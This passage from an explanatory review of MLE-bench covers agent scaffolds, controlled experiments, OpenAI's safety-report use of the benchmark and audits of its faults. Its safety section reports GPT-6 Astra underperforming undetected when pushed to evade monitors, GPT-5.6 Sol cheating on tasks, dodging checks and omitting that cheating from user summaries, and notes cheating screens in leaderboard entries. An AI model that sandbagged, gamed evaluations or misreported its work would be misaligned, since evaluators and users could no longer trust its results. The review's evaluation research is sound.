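The two systems' rule violations also had different consequences. A screen for serious cheating left Claude Code with no score in five contests, which count as contests without a medal. The gap between the two systems' medal totals is also five. When Li and colleagues rejected PRAXIST's best attempt in nine contests, they substituted a clean attempt by the same system. PRAXIST lost a better medal in four of those contests but still had a score in all nine.

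In the 70 contests where both had scores, Claude Code did better in 36 and PRAXIST in 33, with one tie. Small differences in score sometimes decided the medal. In a contest on grading essays, PRAXIST scored 0.8384 and won gold, while Claude Code scored 0.8312 and won no medal. In a contest on predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, both won gold, although Claude Code's error was 0.87 and PRAXIST's was 0.98.

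The cost difference is much clearer. Li and colleagues put the model costs at about $3,054 for PRAXIST and $38,370 for Claude Code, so PRAXIST performed at least comparably for about a twelfth of the cost.

### Scores on smaller subsets

Several developers report results only for MLE-bench Lite, where rates are higher. *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* (warlockee, 2026) reports a single run in which the agent Orze won medals in 20 of the 22 contests. The submission includes a statement that the agent received no information from the test set. OpenAI had already paused the leaderboard when the submission arrived. *MLExpert* (2026) gives results for Nex-N2.5-mini, a small model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time. It won medals in 47.0% of Lite contests with a scaffold built for machine learning and in 36.4% with Claude Code. The lower rate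 is about the same as o1-preview's on these contests in 2024, when o1-preview had twice as much time.

EurekAgent's 85.7% medal rate comes from one run on each of seven Lite contests. Xin and colleagues ran it with Claude Code and the model GLM-5.1, and it won six medals, five of them gold. The best earlier agents in their comparison had a rate of 71.4%, equivalent to five medals, so EurekAgent led by one medal.

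The EurekAgent researchers sorted the Lite contests by how often earlier agents had won medals, then sampled two easy contests, two of medium difficulty and three hard ones. They compared EurekAgent with the top of the earlier agents' reported ranges, which made the comparison harder for EurekAgent. EurekAgent missed only one medal, so it must have won a medal in at least one of the two contests where earlier agents had a medal rate of 0.4%.

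EurekAgent can submit candidate solutions to a hidden evaluator and see their official scores while it works. If those scores came from the benchmark's test set, the agent could use them to tune its solutions to the same answers that determined its medals.

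## What controlled experiments show about the causes of high scores

Leaderboard entries usually differ in model, scaffold and hardware at once. Researchers can separate their effects by running an agent twice and changing only one thing, but few do because every comparison is expensive. Most of the experiments below cover 17 to 30 competitions, so a difference of a few percentage points is often noise.

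### Extra attempts, hours and GPUs in 2024

Chan and colleagues ran the earliest of these experiments on MLE-bench, mostly with GPT-4o. When they compared scaffolds, AIDE won medals more than ten times as often as MLAB but produced only about a quarter more valid submissions, so its lead came mainly from better solutions. Some of MLAB's problems had little to do with machine learning, such as often opening files thousands of lines long, which filled the model's context window.

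To measure the value of repeated attempts, the team used pass@k, which counts a contest as won if any of k attempts earns a medal. If an agent has run n times on a contest and won c medals, the estimate for that contest is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k runs picked at random from the n all failed to win a medal. The benchmark's score is the average over all contests.

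Suppose an agent has run 16 times on a contest and won a medal in 4 of those runs. Its estimated chance of winning at least one medal is 1 − 12/16, or 25%, in one attempt (pass@1) and 1 − 495/1,820, or 73%, in four attempts (pass@4).

o1-preview's medal rate rose from 16.9% with one attempt per contest to 34.1% with eight. If its chance of a medal had been 16.9% in every contest, eight independent attempts would have earned medals in 77% of them. Its chances must have been fairly good in some contests and close to zero in most.

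Pass@k is also an upper limit on what repeated attempts can achieve in practice, because an agent that had to submit only one attempt would sometimes pick the wrong one.

More time helped a little. The team gave GPT-4o 100 hours per contest instead of 24, raised AIDE's limit from 500 programs to 5,000, and graded the agent's current choice every hour. The medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. Many of the medals came within the first couple of hours, and the rest accumulated slowly. The total sometimes fell because AIDE doesn't always choose its best program.

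Adding GPUs made no measurable difference to GPT-4o's medal rate. It won medals in 9.1% of attempts with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, with a standard error of 2 points on the last figure. In the two-GPU logs that the team read, the agent never tried to use the second GPU, so the result is better evidence of how GPT-4o behaves than of how much extra hardware can help.

### Operators, search policies and the environment

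Toledo and colleagues used AIRA-dojo to vary an agent's search policy and its editing operators separately. They tested on the 22 Lite contests, mainly with the model DeepSeek R1.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's environment to AIRA-dojo | AIDE, o1-preview | 35.2% to 45.9% |
| AIDE's operators to the team's own | Greedy search, DeepSeek R1 | 39.8% to 45.5% |
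| Greedy search to Monte Carlo tree search | The team's operators, DeepSeek R1 | 45.5% to about 47% |

The environment, meaning the machine and software on which the agent's code runs, made the largest difference. Changing it raised the score by more than 10 points with the same model and scaffold, which is as large as many leaderboard gaps that readers might credit to a clever design. But the new environment gave the agent an H200 GPU instead of the much weaker A10, let it install software freely, and limited each program to four hours instead of nine, and the comparison doesn't show which of these changes helped.

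The new operators added 5.7 points. They also roughly doubled the amount of text the model generated, so some of the gain may come from extra reasoning rather than better-organised prompts.

Search policy mattered least. With AIDE's operators, the medal rate barely changed whether Monte Carlo tree search explored heavily or not at all. Removing AIDE's summary of earlier attempts also made almost no difference. With the new operators, the greedy and Monte Carlo agents' results differed widely after 3 hours and were level after 10, and clear differences appeared only after 19. The result of comparing search policies can therefore depend on how long the agents run.

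Changes to the search can raise scores when they save running time. Ko and colleagues used predicted outputs to guide five versions of AIDE, which write four candidate programs at each step and run at most one. All five had a higher mean percentile than plain AIDE, and the best version's was 22.1% higher in relative terms.

The choice of model is easier to isolate. *MARS* (2026), which presents the agent of that name, reports results for the AIRA-dojo scaffold with two models in the same environment. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro raised the medal rate from 20.0% to 31.1% and the gold rate from 11.1% to 26.7%. This comparison seems to be on the benchmark's hardest level, because the rates given for other agents match their results on the 15 High contests. But a newer model isn't always better. In Toledo and colleagues' tests, AIDE did better with o1-preview than with the later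 o3.

### Parallel workers and hidden evaluation

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested their agent AIRA_2 by ablation, which means removing one part at a time and measuring the loss. They ran each version three times on 30 contests from all three complexity levels. These are its average percentile ranks, with Gemini 3 Pro as the backbone model except in the last row:

| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
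|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, eight GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Four GPUs | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| One GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Workers write each program in one reply | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Programs report their own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Workers don't build on earlier programs | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Full system with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 |

The standard errors are mostly between 3 and 4 points. They appear to include differences in difficulty between contests, so they probably overstate the uncertainty in comparing two versions on the same contests. Even so, the results show no real difference between four GPUs and eight, and the drop in score when workers can't run code before replying is too small to be sure of.

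Hidden evaluation, in which a separate process scores every program on the same examples, was among the most valuable parts. Without it, the agent scored 15 points lower at 24 hours according to the table, or 13 according to the team's text, and did not improve after that.

Parallel workers helped by about as much, and they kept an advantage when total GPU time was equal. Eight GPUs running for 3 hours scored 59.9, against 56.8 for one GPU running for 24 hours. At 144 GPU hours, the eight-GPU version led by 7.5 points. But when the eight workers kept starting from scratch instead of building on earlier programs, they levelled off at about the score that a single GPU eventually reached with evolutionary search. Most of the lasting benefit came from combining the extra hardware with a shared population of programs.

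The team also fitted a formula to the results, with N workers running for t hours:

P = 100 × g / (g + 1)

g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

With base-10 logarithms, this gives 74 for eight workers after 24 hours, close to the measured 71.8. It can also suggest how to spend a fixed budget. For a budget of C GPU hours, the best number of workers is about

√(2.631 × C / 4.854)

For 24 GPU hours, the formula predicts a percentile of 61 with four workers running for six hours each, compared with 57 for one worker running for 24 hours. The formula fits well within the range the team tested, but its shape is an assumption. It has the score approach 100 as time or workers increase without limit, which no experiment has shown.

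Changing only the model from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro added 9.7 points at 24 hours. This gain is larger than the agent's loss when its workers stopped building on earlier programs, but smaller than its loss without hidden evaluation.

### A plain session against published scaffolds

Brilliantov and colleagues asked how much a scaffold adds when the model, hardware and time are equal. They gave each run one A100 GPU and up to 24 hours. Their 30 contests were nearly the same as those of Hambardzumyan and colleagues, with 5 from Lite, 21 from Medium and 4 from High. They repaired faulty data files in four contests for the comparison with published scaffolds.

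The experiments started with the smallest unit of work, one submission within six hours. In the "chat" version, the model was given the contest description and an overview of the data, replied with a complete program, and received an error message if the program failed. In the other version, it worked in a folder containing the data and could open files, run commands and test its code before submitting.

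Direct access to files and a shell (a command line) had the largest effect in the study. It helped GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, two strong models with downloadable weights, far more than the weaker Gemma 4 31B. Preview releases of DeepSeek V4 gained almost nothing, but the final releases clearly gained. Brilliantov and colleagues suspect that the final releases had more training in coding sessions, which taught them to plan, debug and decide when to stop without a scaffold. Other differences between the releases could also explain the result.

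Next they linked these short sessions into 24-hour runs using four search rules, and compared them with Malena, their single uninterrupted session. These are average percentile ranks on 29 contests with GLM 5.2:

| Method | Submission the agent chose | Best submission it produced | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malena | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
| Upper-confidence rule | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Always improve the best program | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
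| Always improve the latest program | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Independent attempts | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |

The largest difference between any two search rules was 2.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 6.6, so the experiment did not show that any rule was better than the others. Malena's medal rate was 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points higher than theirs, and none of the confidence intervals for those differences included zero. The best submissions from the independent attempts were almost as good as Malena's, so nearly all of the independent attempts' disadvantage came from choosing the wrong submission.

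Additions to Malena's setup did not reliably improve its medal rate, and some lowered it. On 14 of the harder contests, the rate fell from 55.7% to 33.3% when three sessions ran at once and could message each other. When Malena was encouraged to delegate work to helper agents, the rate was 45.2%, a drop that could be due to chance. On the 29 contests, four scheduled reminders of the elapsed time cut the rate from 59.4% to 48.9%. Limiting the context window to 64,000 tokens instead of a million also seemed to lower the rate, but the uncertainty intervals overlapped.

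Finally, the team ran four published scaffolds against Malena. Besides MLEvolve and ScienceFlow, these were Arbor, which keeps a tree of ideas that separate agents test, and AiScientist, a single agent that keeps its records in files. Each cell gives the medal rate, followed by the average percentile rank:

| Scaffold | Kimi K3 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malena | 60.0% / 72.8 | 62.5% / 69.7 | 44.4% / 58.5 | 17.8% / 32.4 |
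| Arbor | 60.0% / 68.5 | 45.8% / 59.3 | 50.0% / 61.2 | – |
| AiScientist | 52.2% / 64.2 | 47.1% / 61.4 | 45.6% / 59.1 | 20.0% / 33.0 |
| MLEvolve | 50.0% / 63.9 | 39.2% / 54.3 | 26.7% / 42.5 | 22.2% / 42.9 |
| ScienceFlow | – | 24.4% / 47.6 | 34.4% / 50.0 | – |

With GLM 5.2, Malena's medal rate was 15.4 points higher than that of the best published scaffold (interval 8.7 to 21.9). With Kimi K3, Malena tied with Arbor on medals and had a higher percentile. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, Arbor and AiScientist were slightly ahead of Malena, but the differences could be due to chance. Malena was clearly behind only with Gemma 4 31B, the weakest model, where MLEvolve beat it by 10.5 percentile points, although their medal rates were too close to tell apart.

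Strong models could do without a search tree, possibly because they can reuse work from earlier in a run. Logs from a contest on identifying whales from photos of their tails show that Malena settled on a two-stage method within the first 17 of 80 saved versions of its code. It spent the rest of the run replacing parts of that method, such as the image model or the threshold for declaring a whale new. It could reuse its trained models and validation code throughout, while a scaffold that starts each attempt from scratch has to rebuild some of them.

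A long session uses more tokens because the scaffold sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn. With GLM 5.2, model usage cost $12.12 per run for Malena and $1.95 for AiScientist. But 24 hours of GPU time cost $24 to $85, so Malena's total was only about 12% to 39% higher than AiScientist's. With Kimi K3, whose generated text costs far more, MLEvolve was the most expensive of the four scaffolds tested.

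Brilliantov and colleagues acknowledge that they could complete only three or four 24-hour runs per contest, so they are more confident that Malena is no worse than the alternatives than about how much better it is. They also acknowledge that they tested few ways of coordinating several agents and that most of their evidence comes from public Kaggle contests, which the models may have seen in training. On NatureBench, a newer set of problems from scientific papers, Malena with GLM 5.2 beat the published result on 21.7% of 40 tasks, compared with 17.5% for AiScientist. With Kimi K3, the two were nearly tied.

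They also built Malena, so they may have tuned it better than the other scaffolds. To reduce this risk, they fixed faults that stopped MLEvolve and ScienceFlow from working with GLM 5.2, and tried other settings for three of the scaffolds. On ten contests with DeepSeek V4 Flash, MLEvolve won no medals when the model's reasoning was set to maximum length, but won medals in 25% of attempts at medium length. The shorter replies left time for 63 programs per run instead of 19. They used the medium setting in their main comparison, but other scaffolds may have had similar problems that nobody found.

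ScienceFlow's result is a reason to take that possibility seriously. Its developers reported 70.2% on the full benchmark with DeepSeek V4 Flash, about twice the 34.4% here. The selection of contests probably explains little of this difference, since MLEvolve and AIBuildAI had nearly the same medal rates on Hambardzumyan and colleagues' 30 contests as on all 75. Having one GPU instead of two would account for about 7 points, by the developers' estimate. Three of the repaired contests had leaked answers, and losing all three medals would lower the rate by another 10 points. A large difference remains, so either the published rate depended on conditions that Brilliantov and colleagues didn't reproduce, or ScienceFlow ran well below its best in their tests.

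### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Toledo and colleagues found that better operators helped, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues found large gains from two parts of their scaffold, but Brilliantov and colleagues found almost nothing worth adding to a plain session. The results differ partly because the studies started from different baselines. Toledo and colleagues' model could only reply with text, and better instructions help such a model more than one that can look up whatever it needs.

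The strength of the model seems to matter too, although the pattern isn't smooth. MLEvolve beat the plain session with Gemma 4 31B but lost to it with the three stronger models. Its deficit was smaller with Kimi K3 than with GLM 5.2, because MLEvolve, like Arbor, did much better with Kimi K3 while Malena hardly changed. Some of Malena's lead with GLM 5.2 may therefore be due to the other scaffolds suiting that model badly.

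Not all small models need a specialised scaffold either. *MLExpert* compares a scaffold built for machine learning with the general-purpose Claude Code on the Lite contests, using three models of the same size. Claude Code won medals more often with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (42.4% against 37.9%) and Ornith-1.5-35B-A3B (47.0% against 39.4%), but less often with Nex-N2.5-mini. The percentages are consistent with 66 attempts each, which would make the gaps only three to seven medals.

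Differences in experimental setup may explain why the two newest studies seem to contradict each other on the value of letting the model run code. It had the largest effect in Brilliantov and colleagues' study but was worth only about 3 points at 24 hours in AIRA_2. Brilliantov and colleagues measured it on a single submission, where the model has few other ways to learn about the data. AIRA_2's simpler workers still had eight GPUs and a population of earlier programs, and the scaffold passed them the output of previous runs. Over many attempts, the search could make up for much of what each worker couldn't find out alone.

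Hidden evaluation didn't improve results when Brilliantov and colleagues tried it with independent attempts over 12 hours. The average percentile went from 62.6 to 61.6. But those attempts didn't build on one another, so a misleading score could harm only the final choice. In AIRA_2, a misleading score can also steer the search towards a bad program for days.

The results on parallel work are also compatible. AIRA_2 gave each worker its own GPU, while Brilliantov and colleagues made three sessions share one. Both teams found that an agent does better when it can build on its earlier work than when it keeps starting over. They differ more on whether the scaffold must organise this or the model can do it alone.

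Brilliantov and colleagues didn't test AIRA_2, and they ran Malena on only one GPU. Their results show that a plain session can match elaborate scaffolds on modest hardware, but they don't show that it could use eight GPUs over three days equally well.

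## Results in AI developers' safety reports

AI companies also test their own new models on machine learning competitions before release. This is one way they check whether a model could speed up AI research enough to need extra precautions. OpenAI publishes its results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards.

### Why OpenAI tests for self-improvement

OpenAI uses the tests for its Preparedness Framework, a policy first published in December 2023 for spotting abilities that could lead to severe harm and planning a response. The framework covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. A model that reaches the High level, or the more serious Critical level, needs matching safeguards.

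OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra at the Critical level in cybersecurity. As a result, OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the model, monitored all work in which Astra used tools, and required alignment tests before most of its staff could use it.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covers the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, sets the High threshold for self-improvement at the equivalent of a capable mid-career research engineer. Machine learning competitions test part of that engineer's job. Chan and colleagues proposed MLE-bench as a measure for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and two similar policies, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

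A competition score is better evidence that a model is below the High level than that it has reached it. A model that can't train a decent image classifier on its own is unlikely to match a research engineer, but one that wins medals may still lack most of the engineer's other skills. This reasoning holds only if low scores come from a lack of ability and not from a poor test setup.

### The 30-contest version

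OpenAI used all 75 contests in its report on o1. It used a subset called MLE-bench-30 from the GPT-5 report of August 2025 until the GPT-5.5 report of April 2026.

OpenAI describes the subset as 30 of the "most interesting and diverse" contests with less than 50 GB of data and a ten-hour limit. The size limit excludes the skin cancer contest that takes up most of MLE-bench Lite's data. OpenAI doesn't explain the ten-hour limit. If it refers to Chan and colleagues' estimates of how long an engineer would need, it also excludes all the High-complexity contests, and the subset is easier than the full benchmark.

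The reports on GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.5 don't list the 30 contests. OpenAI names one example, Molecular Translation, in which entrants identify chemicals from rotated images of molecules. But it gave the same example for o1, when it used all 75 contests, so Molecular Translation may not be one of the 30.

For each contest, the agent gets a virtual machine with a GPU, the data and Kaggle's instructions. The agent normally has 24 hours, although OpenAI allowed up to 100 hours in some experiments. An attempt succeeds if it earns at least a bronze medal, and OpenAI reports pass@1 or pass@k. OpenAI doesn't specify the type of GPU or the scaffold, both of which can change a medal rate by several percentage points, as the controlled experiments on the public benchmark showed.

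With 30 contests, one medal is worth 3.3 percentage points in a single run. For a model that wins medals in 20% of its attempts, the standard error of a single run is about

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 30) = 0.073

or 7 percentage points, treating each attempt as an independent draw. Repeated runs would reduce the error, but OpenAI's descriptions don't say how many it made. A small difference between two models on this test therefore means little.

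### The results from GPT-5 to GPT-6

OpenAI shows the scores in charts. In the text, it gives at most the order of the models:

| Date | Models | Competition test | Result as OpenAI describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 30 contests | GPT-5 Thinking scored lower than the later GPT-5.2-Codex |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | 30 contests | Lower than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, higher than GPT-5 Thinking |
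| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 30 contests | Higher than GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 72 revised problems | No ranking in the text |
| Aug 2026 | Updated GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | Not run | – |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 72 revised problems | No ranking in the text |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | No result reported | – |

GPT-5.2-Codex came out a month after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but did worse in the competitions. But it did better than any earlier OpenAI model on PaperBench, where models reproduce the results of AI research papers. The two tests may require different skills, or the discrepancy may be noise, since OpenAI used only 30 competitions and 10 papers.

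The July 2026 changes were part of a wider revision of the self-improvement tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the company wanted realistic, complete tasks that newer models can attempt. Models were also approaching the maximum score on one old test, and another contained problems that were impossible to solve under the test conditions.

The August update brought new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna to ChatGPT. OpenAI says in its report on the update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), that it skipped the self-improvement tests because the new Sol had similar abilities to the July version, which was already below High. Skipping them is reasonable for a minor update, though it means relying on general intelligence tests to detect any change in research ability.

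### A revised test without human ranks

The new test, MLE-Bench Revised, has 72 problems. OpenAI kept the most informative contests from the original benchmark and replaced the others with problems from 2025 and 2026, which reduces the risk of contamination. The newer problems include the Arc Institute's 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge and a 2026 challenge from OpenADMET, a project on predicting how drugs behave in the body.

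Agents can now make up to three submissions and see how each one scores on the test data. Kaggle's public leaderboard gives similar feedback, but here, as in MLE-Dojo, the same test data seem to provide both the feedback and the final score. With only three submissions, an agent has little opportunity to exploit this. If all three were equally good, the highest score would on average be about 0.85 standard errors too high.

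The scoring has changed more. OpenAI uses a scaffold that spends a lot of computing time on each problem to produce solutions that do well on the hidden test set. It then runs the model without that scaffold and computes the model's percentile rank among those solutions.

The score therefore measures roughly how close a model comes, without elaborate help, to the output of a more expensive system, and no longer compares the model with people. A score of 40 could be well above the gold-medal cutoff in one contest and below bronze in another, depending on how good the reference solutions are.

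OpenAI doesn't say why it stopped scoring models against human ranks, but medals can't distinguish between two models that both earn gold, and strong reference solutions might. OpenAI says the revised version is more informative than the original, though closer to saturation, meaning that models score nearer the maximum. Scores on the two versions aren't comparable, so nobody can use them to measure progress from GPT-5 to GPT-6.

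### How much the competition score counts

OpenAI judges self-improvement from several tests together. Besides the competitions, these were:

| Test | What the model has to do | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI PRs | Reproduce changes that employees made to OpenAI's code | GPT-5.2-Codex |
| Monorepo-Bench | Make similar changes in a large internal code collection | GPT-5.5 |
| PaperBench-10 | Reproduce the results of 10 AI papers from scratch | GPT-5.2-Codex |
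| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Diagnose 20 problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day | GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.5 |
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs in OpenAI's experiments | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware | GPT-5.6, GPT-6 |
| NanoGPT | Shorten the training of a small language model | GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra |
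| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small language model's score on a given test within five hours | GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI concludes from all four results that it can rule out the High level for GPT-5.2-Codex. It does not give a formula for combining the results or a medal rate that would count as High.

The internal tests probably mattered more in the later reports. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives a median score of 50.5% for GPT-5.5 on research debugging, and the best of three models solved only 5.8% of the OpenAI-Proof problems. These figures are easier to relate to a research engineer's work than a medal count is. But the 5.8% was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI later found that some problems in that test were unsolvable. The paragraph that rules out High names the previous model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, instead of GPT-5.5, probably because the text was left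 over from the earlier report.

By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% on debugging, or 32 of the 41 bugs, which OpenAI says is still below its indicative threshold for High. OpenAI mentions no such threshold for the competitions, and it placed GPT-6 Sol and Luna below High in a report that gives self-improvement results only for debugging and low-level code. Both models did slightly worse than their predecessors on debugging. OpenAI doesn't seem to need a competition score to place a model below High, at least when a stronger model in the same family is already below the threshold.

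OpenAI's commentary on GPT-5.6 supports the same interpretation. For three of the other four tests, OpenAI explains what the models still can't do. They solve only some of the difficult bugs, the NanoGPT task is too small to show that they could run a major training project, and on PostTrainBench Lite they often fall back on a narrow set of strategies. OpenAI draws no conclusion from MLE-Bench Revised. It seems to have used the competitions as supporting evidence and based its case for staying below High mainly on the limits found in the other tests.

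### MiniMax and comparisons between developers

Other developers use the benchmark to show what their models can do. The Chinese company MiniMax reports a medal rate of 66.6% on MLE-bench Lite for its model M2.7. This is close to 44 medals in 66 attempts, the number in three full runs. R&D-Agent with GPT-5 reached 68.2% on the same contests.

With 66 attempts, the standard error would be about 6 percentage points, so these two results are too close to rank. Comparing MiniMax's figure with OpenAI's would be even less informative because the companies used different sets of contests. A developer can also pick the scaffold that best suits its model.

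Safety reports are more useful for comparing models from the same developer. If OpenAI kept the contests, hardware and scaffold the same, a large gain from one model to the next would be good evidence of progress. Outsiders can't check whether it did, because the reports don't describe the setup in enough detail for anyone to repeat the test.

### Whether a low score can rule out danger

Judging a model's safety requires an estimate of the most it could do, but a benchmark run shows only what it did in one setup. OpenAI calls its evaluations a lower bound and notes that longer runs, different scaffolds or further training could improve results. In tests by Toledo and colleagues, a better environment alone raised o1-preview's medal rate by more than 10 percentage points.

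A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.6 Sol an incentive to answer questions incorrectly, and OpenAI reports that the model's accuracy did not drop. GPT-6 Astra, however, could underperform in evaluations without being detected when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. This does not show that Astra sandbagged in the competitions.

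Cheating distorts scores in the opposite direction. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, detected so much cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts at software tasks that it did not consider its main measurement reliable. According to OpenAI, METR instead used other test results and incident reports to judge that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. Fully automating AI research would require much more capability than matching one mid-career engineer.

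The UK government's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in machine learning tasks with ImpossibleMLEBench, which tells a model to aim for impossibly good scores. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid the checks it expected. It also often played down or left out its cheating when it summarised its work for the user, though it called the same methods cheating in its private reasoning. For PostTrainBench Lite, OpenAI has a language model look for invalid strategies and gives cheating attempts a score of zero. OpenAI mentions no such check in its description of MLE-Bench Revised.

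## What audits of the benchmark have found

Over the past two years, outsiders and OpenAI's maintainers have found faults in MLE-bench's set of 75 contests, and critics have questioned how some agents got the scores that their developers reported.

### Faults in individual contests

OpenAI's list of known problems covers 11 of the 75 contests:

| Fault | Contests | Likely effect on medal rates |
|---|---|---|
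| The agent's files reveal the answers | Pizza requests, kidney tissue, smartphone positioning, gesture recognition | Higher |
| Data or columns are missing | Magnetic interactions in molecules, catheters in chest X-rays | Lower |
| The test set has the wrong speakers and labels | Spoken commands | Unclear |
| The files fail an integrity check | Neutrino detection | Unclear |
| Human scores are nearly tied | Toxic comments, two practice contests | Tiny differences decide medals |

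One field in the pizza contest's data holds the username of the person who gave the pizza, if known, so a name there means the request succeeded. The maintainers warn that this field makes perfect prediction trivial and recommend dropping the contest.

An agent can benefit from this without trying to cheat. If its training script feeds every column into a model, the model will learn to rely on this one because it predicts the outcome better than anything in the request itself. Some human entrants may have benefited too. The gap between the silver and gold cutoffs is unusually large, as would be expected if a few teams had found a shortcut.

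In the speech contest, entrants identify short spoken commands. Voices and microphones differ, so a fair test uses speakers who don't appear in the training data. Chan and colleagues took this kind of precaution with the lung patients, but their script for the speech contest doesn't separate speakers between the training and test sets. A model can therefore score higher than it would on new voices. If the agent also splits its validation data at random, its validation score will be too high for the same reason. The script also leaves many more kinds of label in the test set than the contest should have, which probably lowers scores. The two errors probably push scores in opposite directions, and a medal rate doesn't show which has the larger effect.

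OpenAI has postponed the repairs because changing the contests would invalidate results already on the leaderboard. It plans to release all the fixes together in a second version of the benchmark. Until then, it asks developers to keep counting the faulty contests in their overall scores, which makes results easier to compare but leaves the errors in every score.

For their comparison of scaffolds, Brilliantov and colleagues removed leaked answers from the kidney, smartphone and gesture contests and restored the missing structures in the molecule contest. They changed only the files the agent receives, so the split and the hidden answers stayed the same.

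Their agent Malena won medals in 59.4% of attempts at 29 unrepaired contests and in 62.5% of attempts at 30 contests that included the repaired ones. The extra contest and the repair to the molecule contest may have raised the second score, but Malena didn't need the leaks to score well. The figures don't show whether it used the leaks when they were available.

These faults also affect OpenAI's safety tests. Brilliantov and colleagues' list differs from the one in OpenAI's GPT-5 report by only one contest, and all four faulty contests were among OpenAI's 30. If OpenAI used the public files, leaked answers could have supplied up to three medals, or 10 percentage points. OpenAI's list also includes Molecular Translation and at least four High-complexity contests, so the ten-hour limit in OpenAI's description did not exclude High-complexity contests.

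### Reconstructed test sets and real Kaggle ranks

Kulibaba and colleagues checked whether agents that win medals on reconstructed test sets also win them on Kaggle. They ran six combinations of agent and model once each on the 15 Lite contests in Kompete-bench, with six hours per contest. They then compared the medals on MLE-bench's test sets with those that the agents would have won on Kaggle's real leaderboards. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of medals out of 15:

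| Agent and model | MLE-bench | Kaggle | Same contest on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, o1-preview | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| R&D-Agent, o1-preview | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| AIDE, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| R&D-Agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| ML-Master, DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| MLE-STAR, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 9 | 3 |

The agents won half as many medals on Kaggle as on MLE-bench. More surprisingly, only three of the nine Kaggle medals came in contests where the same agent also won a medal on MLE-bench. Assigning each agent's Kaggle medals to the 15 contests at random would produce about two such matches on average. If the reconstructed test sets differed only in being a little easier, nearly all nine Kaggle medals should have had a match.

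Chance may explain part of the difference in totals. In 21 cases an agent won a medal on only one of the two test sets, and in 15 of these the medal was on MLE-bench. If either test set were equally likely to yield the medal, a split at least this uneven would happen about 8% of the time. The cases are also not fully independent, because all six combinations attempted the same contests. An agent must produce separate predictions for each test set, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between attempts. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a medal in a single contest is unreliable than that MLE-bench doubles medal rates.

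If agents do win more medals on MLE-bench than they would on Kaggle, it is probably because the new test examples are easier. Agents have less training data on MLE-bench, which should lower their scores. But a random split can raise scores by more than that if it puts closely related examples in both the training and test sets, as it does with recordings from the same speakers in the speech contest.

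Chan and colleagues defend their test sets mainly by reporting that sample and gold-medal submissions gave results consistent with the human leaderboard. That check would catch a badly broken test set, but it gives little evidence of how accurate the scoring is near the bronze cutoff. A sample submission scores far below that cutoff and a gold-medal solution scores above it, so both can look right even if bronze has become somewhat easier to win. A more demanding check would score human solutions from just above and below the cutoff on both the original and new test sets.

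### Tests for contamination

A model trained on a contest's winning solutions could reuse their ideas without copying any code, which makes contamination hard to detect. In 2024, Chan and colleagues looked for it in two ways.

They first measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model, the version before further training as an assistant, was with each contest. For a text of n tokens, they calculated

familiarity = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

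where each p is the probability that the model gives to the next token after reading the ones before it. A model that has memorised a text gives each token a probability close to 1. The team averaged the result over the contest's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, which are usually the winners' accounts of their methods. They then compared familiarity with GPT-4o's normalized score in the contest and found no correlation.

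This is fairly weak evidence against contamination. A model can predict a plainly written post well even if it has never been trained on it. Posts about famous contests may also be copied more widely, and if those contests also draw stronger competitors, the tougher competition could hide any benefit from familiarity.

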